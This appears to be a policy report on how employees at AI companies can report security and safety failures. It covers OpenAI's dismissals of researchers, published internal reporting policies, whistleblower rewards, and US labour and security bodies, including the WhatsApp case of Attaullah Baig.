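In April 2024, OpenAI was reported to have fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner had earlier sent board members his memo on Chinese espionage. He later said on a podcast, discussed in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, that the "leak" was a brainstorming document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also said the company told him that it fired him, instead of giving him a warning, because of the memo. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

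Another dispute, in January 2026, involved safety more than security. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger legal protection, point out that almost nobody could prove this was retaliation. An outsider would find it about as hard to prove that it was not.

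The best-documented and most recent case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. All three wanted AI companies to keep models' written reasoning visible, so that people can check what the models are doing. Balesni had drafted a proposal for companies to rule out designs that hide this reasoning. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was on the team working with METR, another non-profit, on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

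On 1 September the technology site The Information published details of how OpenAI's newest model worked, and the company started looking for the source. Its investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt of the leak. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later the company dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders. These details come from a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

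OpenAI has defended the firings, but only in general terms. It said on 1 October that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. It also said that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers say nobody has told them in writing what information they mishandled.

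Wang's case differs from the other two. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. According to Wang, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to the email account, but it did not. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once, she says. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. If Wang is right, she had twice reported a small security failure of the kind that staff are best placed to notice.

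Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The three had criticised the industry openly for weeks before they lost their jobs. On 10 September Balesni posted that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone, and the next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A company that punished all dissent would presumably have acted sooner. But public posts about extinction may bother a company less than private pressure to change how it designs its models or to give outside investigators more access.

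### Why outsiders can seldom tell

Timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, though people look to it first. An employee who raises a concern every month will have raised one within a month of her dismissal, whatever the reason for it.

Counting dismissals does not settle whether a company retaliates either. Suppose a company dismisses 2% of its staff for misconduct each year, and 100 employees have raised security concerns. About two of those 100 would lose their jobs even if the company never retaliated. If it dismisses five, an outsider would naturally guess that three of the dismissals were retaliation, but could not tell which three. Even without retaliation, five or more dismissals would happen by chance in about one year in 20.

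Security failures are harder to report because the report can itself be a security breach. A message to an outside investigator about a weak sandbox may contain the information the investigator needs, but it may also reveal how the company's systems work. A manager who dismisses the employee who sent it can have both facts in mind, and may not know which one decided the matter.

The most useful evidence would be how the company treated people who broke the same rule but had not raised concerns. Korbak says that self-deleting messages are a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. If so, other OpenAI staff have probably used them for work, and it would help to know whether any of them lost their jobs and whether the rule was in writing before the researchers began to complain. The company holds these records but says it generally keeps employment matters private. That protects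 the dismissed employee as well as the company, but outsiders can only guess at the reason for the dismissal. A court or labour agency can demand the records and apply a legal test.

Colleagues have to guess too, and their guesses affect whether they report. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers fear the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals has chilled a culture of open disagreement. A chilling effect is a perception among staff that management discourages or suppresses concerns, and it can arise even if every dismissal was deserved. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations, though he is not a neutral witness. For the engineer with $1.2 million in unvested shares, each percentage point added to her estimate of the chance of retaliation raises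 the expected cost of speaking up by $12,000. If the news from OpenAI moved that estimate from 5% to 10%, none of the three changes in the table would be certain to persuade her to report, and a good record of fixing problems would no longer be enough.

### Paying people to report

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. It has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. That is an average of about $5 million each, though a few huge awards could account for much of the total.

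Most people who send in a tip get nothing. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. That suggests roughly one tip in 530 earns an award, though the estimate is crude because awards often relate to tips from earlier years. A one-in-530 chance of $5 million is worth a little over $9,000, which is too little for the engineer, who needs $32,000 to break even. She would need a chance of about one in 150. That may be realistic for someone with access logs to back up her report, since many tips are worthless.

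The size of the penalty matters too. An employee who loses $1.2 million in shares would need a penalty of $4 million to recover that amount from a 30% award, or $12 million from a 10% award. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI whistleblowers unless penalties are very large, since whistleblowers may be giving up unusually lucrative careers. But if the failure breaks no law, there is no penalty and therefore no award.

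Rewards seem to produce more reports. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that reached this conclusion, and it fits the finding by Dyck and colleagues that employees reveal a larger share of frauds in health care, where they can claim part of the money. The 30 cases provide little evidence on this, because only four of those whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Experiments have given mixed results on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

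Rewards also attract bad tips. Beri and Baker argue that this does little harm as long as false tips fail, because companies that obey the law then have nothing to fear. But someone still has to read them. Critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50people to review tens of thousands of tips a year. At 25,000 tips, that is at least 500 per person. A report about exposed model weights could wait in such a queue for weeks while a thief exploits the flaw.

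The most important objection to rewards for security is that a regulator's reward may draw reports away from the employer. That delays a response, because the regulator has to read the tip, contact the company and persuade it to act. If the penalty grows with the damage, offering employees a share of it could even give them a reason to wait. In the 30 cases, half of the whistleblowers went outside first although hardly any of them could expect an award, so money is probably not the only reason people do this. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying the same award to employees who told their employer first, and by counting any delay in reporting against them.

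An employer could also offer its own reward for internal reports. The $6,500 that OpenAI paid the Hacktron researchers would not change the engineer's mind. A much larger sum might, though it would also tempt staff to leave a flaw in place for a friend to find.

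## Reporting channels inside AI companies

Staff at an AI company can usually report concerns to one of several internal recipients, from their own manager to an anonymous hotline. OpenAI has published the most detail about how its channels work. Its 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, replaced a three-page version from October 2024. The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It asks contractors to tell their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. This rule is odd for security concerns because contractors who follow it could send details of a weakness in OpenAI's systems to a staffing agency.

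### An engineer's report at OpenAI

Suppose the engineer who found the contractor's account with access to unreleased weights works at OpenAI. Her manager may be able to get the account closed that afternoon. OpenAI tells managers to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly, but a manager can stop a report by doing nothing, and nobody else will notice because nobody else has a copy. The engineer hears only what the manager chooses to tell her. In this case the manager granted the access, so she has good reason to report to someone else, which OpenAI allows.

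An engineer who finds a security failure at OpenAI could report it to Global Security Investigations, a team on the company's list of recipients. Its staff would probably understand the problem faster than anyone in human resources. But the same team looks for leaks, and its investigators questioned Balesni, Korbak and Wang before OpenAI dismissed them, Hindustan Times reported. If the engineer had copied an access log to her own laptop as evidence, she would be disclosing that to the team that might investigate her for it.

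OpenAI's examples of security misconduct also include "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels", so it had a written rule against unapproved channels months before Korbak used Signal during the Hugging Face investigation. The rule doesn't mention Signal or disappearing messages.

An OpenAI employee who wants to stay anonymous can use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. Lines like this usually give the reporter a password, so that she can log in later and answer an investigator's questions without giving her name. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify her. The 2024 version of its reporting policy also forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters (OpenAI, 2024), but the confidentiality section of the 2026 version contains no such ban. OpenAI may have dropped the rule by accident, but it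 was useful because a manager can often guess who wrote a report from its details, even without metadata.

OpenAI's Compliance team manages the Integrity Line and oversees the follow-up to each report, which depends on whether the report concerns misconduct or an "AI Safety Concern".

OpenAI investigates misconduct reports. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security's lawyers. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or a company policy, then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The engineer who filed the report should get an update within 30 days, barring special circumstances. A report may go no further if it is too vague to investigate or the investigator finds that nobody broke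 a rule.

When someone raises an AI safety concern at OpenAI, Compliance consults subject experts and asks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, the matter can end there. OpenAI stresses that this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over, and warns that they may not be completely satisfied with the result.

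The contractor's account is hard to classify. OpenAI's examples of security misconduct are all things a person does wrong, such as bypassing access controls or mishandling restricted data. The account describes misconduct if the contractor bypassed a control, but if the manager approved the access in the normal way, perhaps nobody broke a rule, even though the weights are just as exposed. Unmonitored agents are more clearly a safety concern, because OpenAI gives weaknesses in monitoring as an example of one. So a security failure gets an investigation if someone is at fault, but otherwise may get only a review.

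That review would do little about a risk that executives have knowingly accepted. When two OpenAI employees warned top executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests, the executives replied that testing had to go ahead. If the employees had then gone to Compliance, it could have concluded that the right people had made the decision and knew the facts. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a compliance officer can't judge whether a sandbox is safe enough, and that a company could hardly function if everyone who lost an argument could start an investigation. But the resulting review is better at catching uninformed decisions than reckless ones.

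OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct, and Compliance may take a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. In each case, someone below the board decides whether the board hears about it. The policy gives the engineer no appeal and no direct route upwards, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). She could still write to a director, as Aschenbrenner did, but then none of the policy's deadlines would apply. Those deadlines cover only OpenAI's replies to her, not closing the account.

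### What other companies have published

Anthropic published a narrower procedure in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for testing and securing its models as they become more dangerous. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside firm that runs hotlines. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The president is also an executive, so even those reports stay within management. Anthropic said it had policies for other kinds of misconduct, but it had not published them.

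Whether a security failure counts as a breach depends on what Anthropic's rules require at the time. Anthropic (2023) publicly logs changes to these rules. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to address. After that, an engineer who showed that a skilled colleague could steal model weights might not have been reporting a breach. Anthropic has since rewritten the rules, but it can still narrow or widen the channel by editing them. In March 2026, it posted an update that added reporting channels and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should help employees who doubt their own judgement, because asking a question takes less courage than making an accusation.

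AIWI found in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, because OpenAI's policy also applies only to people who work for the company in some way, and publishing it has let outsiders find its gaps.

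| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Google DeepMind and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Employees, contractors and others providing services | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Employees | Unpublished |
| Security failures named | Yes, mainly as rule-breaking by a person | Only if they breach the Responsible Scaling Policy | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through NAVEX | Unpublished | Unpublished |
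| Route past management | Only if Compliance or an investigator passes it to a board committee | To the president if the report concerns the officer in charge (2025 version) | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Regular outcome figures | None | None, though it gave METR some informally | None | None |

An "unpublished" policy may still exist. Google DeepMind might run an excellent hotline, but an engineer considering a job there could not find out before joining. Microsoft is missing from the table because AIWI's comparison leaves it out. It had a busy team for reports of security flaws, but Harris says he had nowhere to go after that team turned him down. His experience suggests checking whether a policy gives employees a way to escalate a rejected report.

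### Changes since the summer of 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack in August concerned its models more than its reporting channels. It paused some training and put more computing power into understanding how its systems reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reuters, citing a single source, reported that OpenAI also moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems onto security work, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. In November OpenAI raised its rewards for people who find flaws in its systems to as much as $172,000 for an exceptional finding, but its Raising Concerns Policy mentions no reward for staff.

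Outside assessors are the closest thing to a new reporting channel. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose researchers will examine its safety work from inside the company. These assessors could be ideal people to tell about an unmonitored agent, since they would understand the problem and would not answer to the manager who caused it.

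OpenAI's terms make it difficult for employees to raise concerns with outside assessors. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessing organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The blogger thezvi set out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good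 Evaluators*, and called the choice of assessors good but their access well short of what Altman had promised.

Anthropic has gone further, at least on paper. It has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" and says its employees should share information with them, except for a few categories such as model design.

Staff also need to know whether talking to an assessor is safe. OpenAI's policy protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, legislators and similar public bodies, which do not include METR. Balesni says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Korbak's request for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors seems sensible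 whoever is right, and such rules would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 urging AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and later to publish figures on how well their reporting channels work. More than 30 organisations and experts backed it, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to wallstreet-online's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*. At the time, OpenAI was the only large AI company that had published its policy.

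Anthropic published its procedure five months later, and OpenAI published its longer policy a month after that. AIWI judged that the new OpenAI policy significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI's comments arrived, so AIWI can't take full credit for the changes. AIWI still wants OpenAI to say how independent Compliance is from the legal department and executives, and how it measures whether the channel works.

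AIWI also interviewed current and former employees of AI companies and says that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's channel. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure, and another expected subtle consequences for using it rather than dismissal. This evidence is weak, because AIWI's announcement quoted two people without giving the number of interviews, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are likely to be unhappier than their colleagues. AIWI says that every insider it spoke to wanted companies to publish their policies, which also suggests that the interviewees were not a cross-section of staff. The interviews show that some employees distrust these channels, but not what proportion do.

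Outcome figures would be more informative. AIWI suggests publishing the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. For security, the time each confirmed failure took to fix after somebody reported it would be more useful. A company could publish the median time without revealing any specific weakness.

### Hotline reports and lawsuits

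The best statistics on internal channels come from other industries. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through the internal systems of more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, the firm that Anthropic uses, and covered some 15 years, according to an interview with Welch published by JD Supra. That is roughly 130 reports per company per year, or more if many companies joined partway through.

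Stubben and Welch compared companies whose staff used the internal reporting system a lot with companies whose staff used it little. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies with more reports faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) interprets a high number of reports as a sign that management is trying to deal with its problems early.

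Good management could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Suppose 500 well-run companies each receive 200 reports a year and face one lawsuit, while 500 badly run companies each receive 60 reports and face three. Across all 1,000 companies, more reports would be associated with fewer lawsuits, even if the hotlines never prevented one. A badly run company that doubled its reports by putting up posters would still face three lawsuits. This explanation is a serious possibility because the two professors wrote in an article for NAVEX Global (2018) that companies that used their systems more were typically more profitable and had been in business longer. Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but management quality is much harder to measure.

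A law that requires only some companies to open a reporting channel would allow a better test. The EU's whistleblowing directive requires a channel in organisations with 50 or more staff, so researchers could compare companies with 55 employees to companies with 45, before and after the rule took effect. Companies that small seldom face large fines, so the study would need thousands of companies.

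Another reason for caution is that NAVEX sells hotlines and owns the data, so outsiders cannot easily check the result. The reports also concerned matters such as stolen assets, harassment and financial manipulation, and a company that loses its model weights to a spy may face no fine or lawsuit. The study is therefore weak evidence that hotlines prevent security failures, but it is better evidence that companies should not treat a lack of reports as good news. Compliance officers told the two professors that many executive teams had a "goal" of zero reports. The professors pointed out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling staff about the hotline.

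### Whether to report internally first

Employees have reason to report a security failure to their employer first, because the employer can block an open route to the model weights within hours and because fewer people learn the details of a weakness that is still unfixed.

However, the person who receives an internal report may be the one who accepted the risk it describes, and the employer learns from the report whom to punish. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that about 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, compared with 95% of the people in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If those percentages applied to a hypothetical group of 100 whistleblowers, 20 of whom were punished, retaliation would affect 19 of the 75 who reported internally first (25%) and one of the 25 who reported externally first (4%).

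The true gap is probably smaller than sixfold, because the two percentages describe different groups of people. It may also have more to do with being identified than with reporting internally, since an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know about. An anonymous internal report might carry much less risk.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made the same criticism of OpenAI's earlier arrangements. OpenAI has since given Compliance the central role, though its legal department can still receive reports.

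How long the engineer would have to wait for an answer matters as much as how far she trusts the company. Suppose an internal report gets the contractor's account closed in one day if it works, and an external report takes 30 days. She plans to go outside if she hears nothing useful within a week. If the internal report fails, the account stays open for 37 days. Reporting internally first then gives the shorter expected exposure as long as the chance of a fix is above about 19%:

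chance × 1 day + (1 − chance) × 37 days < 30 days

If the employee waits the full 30 days that OpenAI allows for an update, a failed internal report leaves the account open for 60 days, and the chance of a fix has to be above about 51% for reporting internally first to be the better choice. A quicker answer lowers that threshold, so a company that responds quickly can persuade even fairly distrustful staff to report internally first. This calculation leaves out retaliation and the possibility that someone destroys the evidence while she waits.

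The chance of a fix depends heavily on why the failure exists. If the contractor's access is a mistake that nobody senior knows about, the company has strong reason to correct it, and the 19% threshold looks easy to meet. If executives have already heard the warning and accepted the risk, a second internal report will probably fail, and waiting for the answer gives a thief more time. AIWI advises staff to consider how likely it is that senior management is unaware of the problem, and to see an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious. Seeing a lawyer first is sound advice in a dispute over monitoring that has lasted months, but an engineer who finds an open path to the weights may not have a week to look for one.

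## How labour, security and regulatory bodies handle a report

No single US body handles every aspect of a security failure that an engineer reports outside her company. A labour body decides whether her employer punished her for reporting. A security body looks for a threat, such as a thief or a spy, and tries to stop it. A regulator decides whether the company broke a rule and must fix something. The same facts can make a strong case at one body and no case at another.

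Suppose the engineer works in California for a publicly traded AI developer. On 2 March she finds that contractors can copy the weights of an unreleased model and emails her director about it. On 20 April, with the contractors' access still in place, the company demotes her, citing missed deadlines, and cuts her pay by $80,000 a year.

### Complaining to a labour body

The main federal law she could use is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. It forbids publicly traded companies from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to a supervisor or the government. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists these as breaches of securities law or SEC rules, and shareholder, bank, mail and wire fraud. Security failures are not on the list, so the engineer has to connect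 the contractors' access to one of these violations. If her employer were privately held, the Act would generally not help her.

She has 180 days from the demotion, until 17 October, to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. OSHA also handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 other laws, and the rules vary a lot between them. For example, someone whose employer punishes him for reporting a workplace hazard has only 30 days to complain and cannot sue on his own, according to OSHA's *How We Investigate Whistleblower Complaints under the OSH Act* (2025).

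An OSHA investigator asks the company for its response, interviews witnesses and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The investigator does not examine the reported security failure, such as who can access the model weights. Either side can object to the findings and get a fresh hearing before a judge at the Department of Labor. If the department has not made a final decision after 180 days, the whistleblower can move the case to federal court.

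To win, she has to show that she made a report the law protects, that the company knew or suspected she had made it, that the company then harmed her, and that her report was a contributing factor in the harm. A contributing factor is anything that played even a small part in the decision. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. If she shows all this, the company can avoid liability only by proving, with "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have demoted her anyway.

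This last step matters most when an employer has mixed motives. Suppose a judge accepts that the engineer's report played some part, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have demoted her for the missed deadlines regardless. Under an ordinary test she would have to prove that she would have kept her position but for the report, and she would lose. Under Sarbanes-Oxley the company has to prove the opposite, and 60% is not enough. The law puts no number on "clear and convincing", but taking it to mean about 75% gives these results:

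| Chance that the company would have demoted her anyway | Ordinary test | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | She wins | She wins |
| 60% | She loses | She wins |
| 85% | She loses | She loses |

California uses the same two steps under section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which LawAI considers the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. The section covers private companies as well as listed ones, and reports about a breach of any law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company. But the engineer still needs to have reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke a law, and giving contractors too much access may not break one. Many other states have a similar gap. Wilson and colleagues count 44 that forbid dismissals contrary to public policy, but courts there have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute that the employer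 violated. (California's newer AI law protects some reports of danger that involve no breach.)

Few people complain under Sarbanes-Oxley. OSHA completed 3,649 retaliation cases in its 2023 financial year, of which 114 (about 3%) were under Sarbanes-Oxley, down from 163 in 2018. The 2023 figures were still the latest on OSHA's *Data and Statistics* page in 2026.

OSHA also reports, for each law, how many cases ended in a finding of merit, a settlement, a dismissal, a withdrawal or a move to federal court. These counts do not show how carefully OSHA investigated. The Department of Labor's inspector general examined that in an audit covering a year of cases, ending in October 2009, under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws. According to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*, OSHA found merit in 2% of the cases, while 77% were dismissed or withdrawn. The remaining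 21% presumably ended mostly in settlements, so perhaps one complainant in four or five got something. The audit also found that about 80% of investigations had skipped at least one essential step, so the dismissals are poor evidence that the complaints were bad. These results are too old to give a reliable estimate of the engineer's chances today.

OSHA can order substantial remedies when it finds retaliation. In February 2026 the Department of Labor (2026) ordered two Houston construction companies to rehire two workers they had fired for raising asbestos concerns, and to pay more than $200,000 in back wages and damages. But complainants may wait a long time. Wilson and colleagues report that OSHA took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by Boeing whistleblower John Barnett. According to JD Supra, a budget proposal for 2027 would leave OSHA with 76 whistleblower staff, about 67%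 of the current number, to handle workplace-safety complaints. Sarbanes-Oxley complaints would presumably go to another office, whose staff might need time to learn the work.

The National Labor Relations Board protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. Two engineers who jointly protest about a demotion have a better claim there than one who reports exposed model weights. Workers have six months to file a charge, and the board's general counsel alone decides whether to pursue it, so a change of administration can matter a great deal. In January 2025 the general counsel's office issued a complaint against Apple, partly over an email in which chief executive Tim Cook told all staff that people who leak confidential information "do not belong here". Such an email could easily discourage someone from raising a security concern, but Insurance Journal (2025) reported that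 the office withdrew the claim that September, along with many others.

### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, from 2021 to 2025, filed a lawsuit that brings a security report under a law about fraud. He says that a simulated attack, run with Meta's central security team, showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to users' personal data and could take it without leaving a trace. *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) lists six failures that Baig says he presented to senior leaders in October 2022. WhatsApp allegedly had no full list of the data it collected or where it kept them, did not monitor who opened them, and had no round-the-clock team watching for intruders. Baig also says that about 100,000 users a day were losing control of their accounts.

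Baig says his supervisor first criticised his performance three days after he raised his concerns, and had praised him three months earlier. He wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in January 2024, and sent a tip to the SEC that November. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), he told Zuckerberg about the tip in December, and told Meta about a complaint to OSHA roughly a month before the company moved to dismiss him. Meta told him in February 2025 that it was dismissing him for poor performance, and his job ended in April.

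Meta denies retaliating. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, called the suit "a familiar playbook" in which someone dismissed for poor performance makes distorted claims in public. The two sides also dispute Baig's title, though it has little bearing on whether 1,500 engineers could copy the data. Baig describes himself as the former head of security, but another spokesman said he was a software engineering manager with several directors above him and never held that role. Baig's lawyer responded with emails, given to Bloomberg, in which Meta employees called him head of security.

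OSHA sided with Meta. In a letter quoted in CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* (2025), the agency wrote that Baig's reports probably did not meet the legal standard of being "objectively reasonable". It also saw no likely link between his reports and his treatment because, according to documents Baig supplied, Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour. WhatsApp says the investigation cleared it of wrongdoing in the firing, but OSHA did not rule on the security of the data.

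Baig took the case to a federal court in September 2025, relying on the 180-day rule. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed it but let him try again. She found that he had not alleged enough to show he reasonably believed he was reporting breaches of SEC rules, and that his tip to the SEC lacked detail. His account of securities fraud also lacked facts "approximating a misrepresentation by Meta" (ruling quoted in Li, 2026). *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) adds that he had not pleaded facts to support wire fraud. *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (Kim, 2026) reports that his complaints did not concern internal accounting controls either. A report of a serious security failure can therefore fall outside the Act even if it is true.

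Baig did better with later versions of his complaint. In September 2026 the court accepted that he had plausibly alleged protected reports about breaches of SEC rules, and let part of the suit continue (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). Meta then argued that he had not shown that the managers who allegedly punished him knew about those reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). On 27 November the judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the retaliation claim, because Baig had plausibly alleged that they knew or suspected he had accused Meta of misleading investors about its privacy programme (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*). A judge takes the alleged facts as true at this stage, so Baig still has to prove them, and Meta can try to show that it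 would have dismissed him anyway.

The invented engineer's email of 2 March has the same weakness as Baig's first complaint if it says only that contractors can copy the weights. It would be much stronger if it also said that the company falsely tells investors in its annual report that it restricts access to the weights. She would need to believe this with good reason. Most engineers who find an open route to the weights are unlikely to check the annual report before emailing their director.

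The argument about what Meta's managers knew also illustrates a drawback of anonymity. If an employer guesses who wrote an anonymous report and demotes her, she has to prove that the employer had guessed she wrote it.

### Calling in a security body

The FBI investigates spying, computer break-ins and the theft of trade secrets. The engineer can send it an anonymous tip, even if she hasn't suffered retaliation. There is no filing deadline, although prosecutors usually have to bring charges within five years of a crime. FBI agents can get search warrants, seize laptops and make arrests, as they did after OpenAI staff found the recorder in their conference room. But the engineer has found only that contractors could copy the weights. If none of them has, the agents have no theft to investigate. They also can't order the company to close the accounts. Her tip would be far more urgent if she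 had a log showing that a contractor downloaded the weights last night.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, takes reports of weaknesses as well as attacks. Its staff are most useful for flaws in products that many organisations use, such as the login flaw that Andrew Harris found at Microsoft, because they can contact the maker, help coordinate a repair and warn other users. They are less useful for a flaw confined to one company, such as an overlong access list at an AI developer. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix their own systems, but it can generally offer private developers only advice and help.

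The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, might take an interest if some of the contractors are foreign citizens. Under US export rules, giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology can count as an export even if nobody leaves the country. The bureau can fine a company or restrict its right to export. It is unclear, though, whether model weights are controlled technology. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the department announced in May that it was rescinding it. LawAI had suggested the bureau as the natural recipient for AI whistleblowers' reports, provided it kept the job the Biden administration gave it of collecting information from frontier developers.

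None of these three bodies can give the engineer her old position back. Federal law makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. OpenAI employees cited this provision in a 2024 complaint to the SEC. But a prosecution would punish whoever retaliated, and the engineer cannot start one herself. The law also might not cover a report of a weakness that nobody has exploited.

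The same problem affects the evidence she sends. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", as quoted by LawAI. A report to CISA about careless but lawful access may therefore have less protection than a report to the FBI about a theft. Wilson and colleagues point out that whistleblowers can often describe a risk without revealing a trade secret. For example, the engineer could say how many contractors have access to the weights without explaining how the company stores them or attaching any code.

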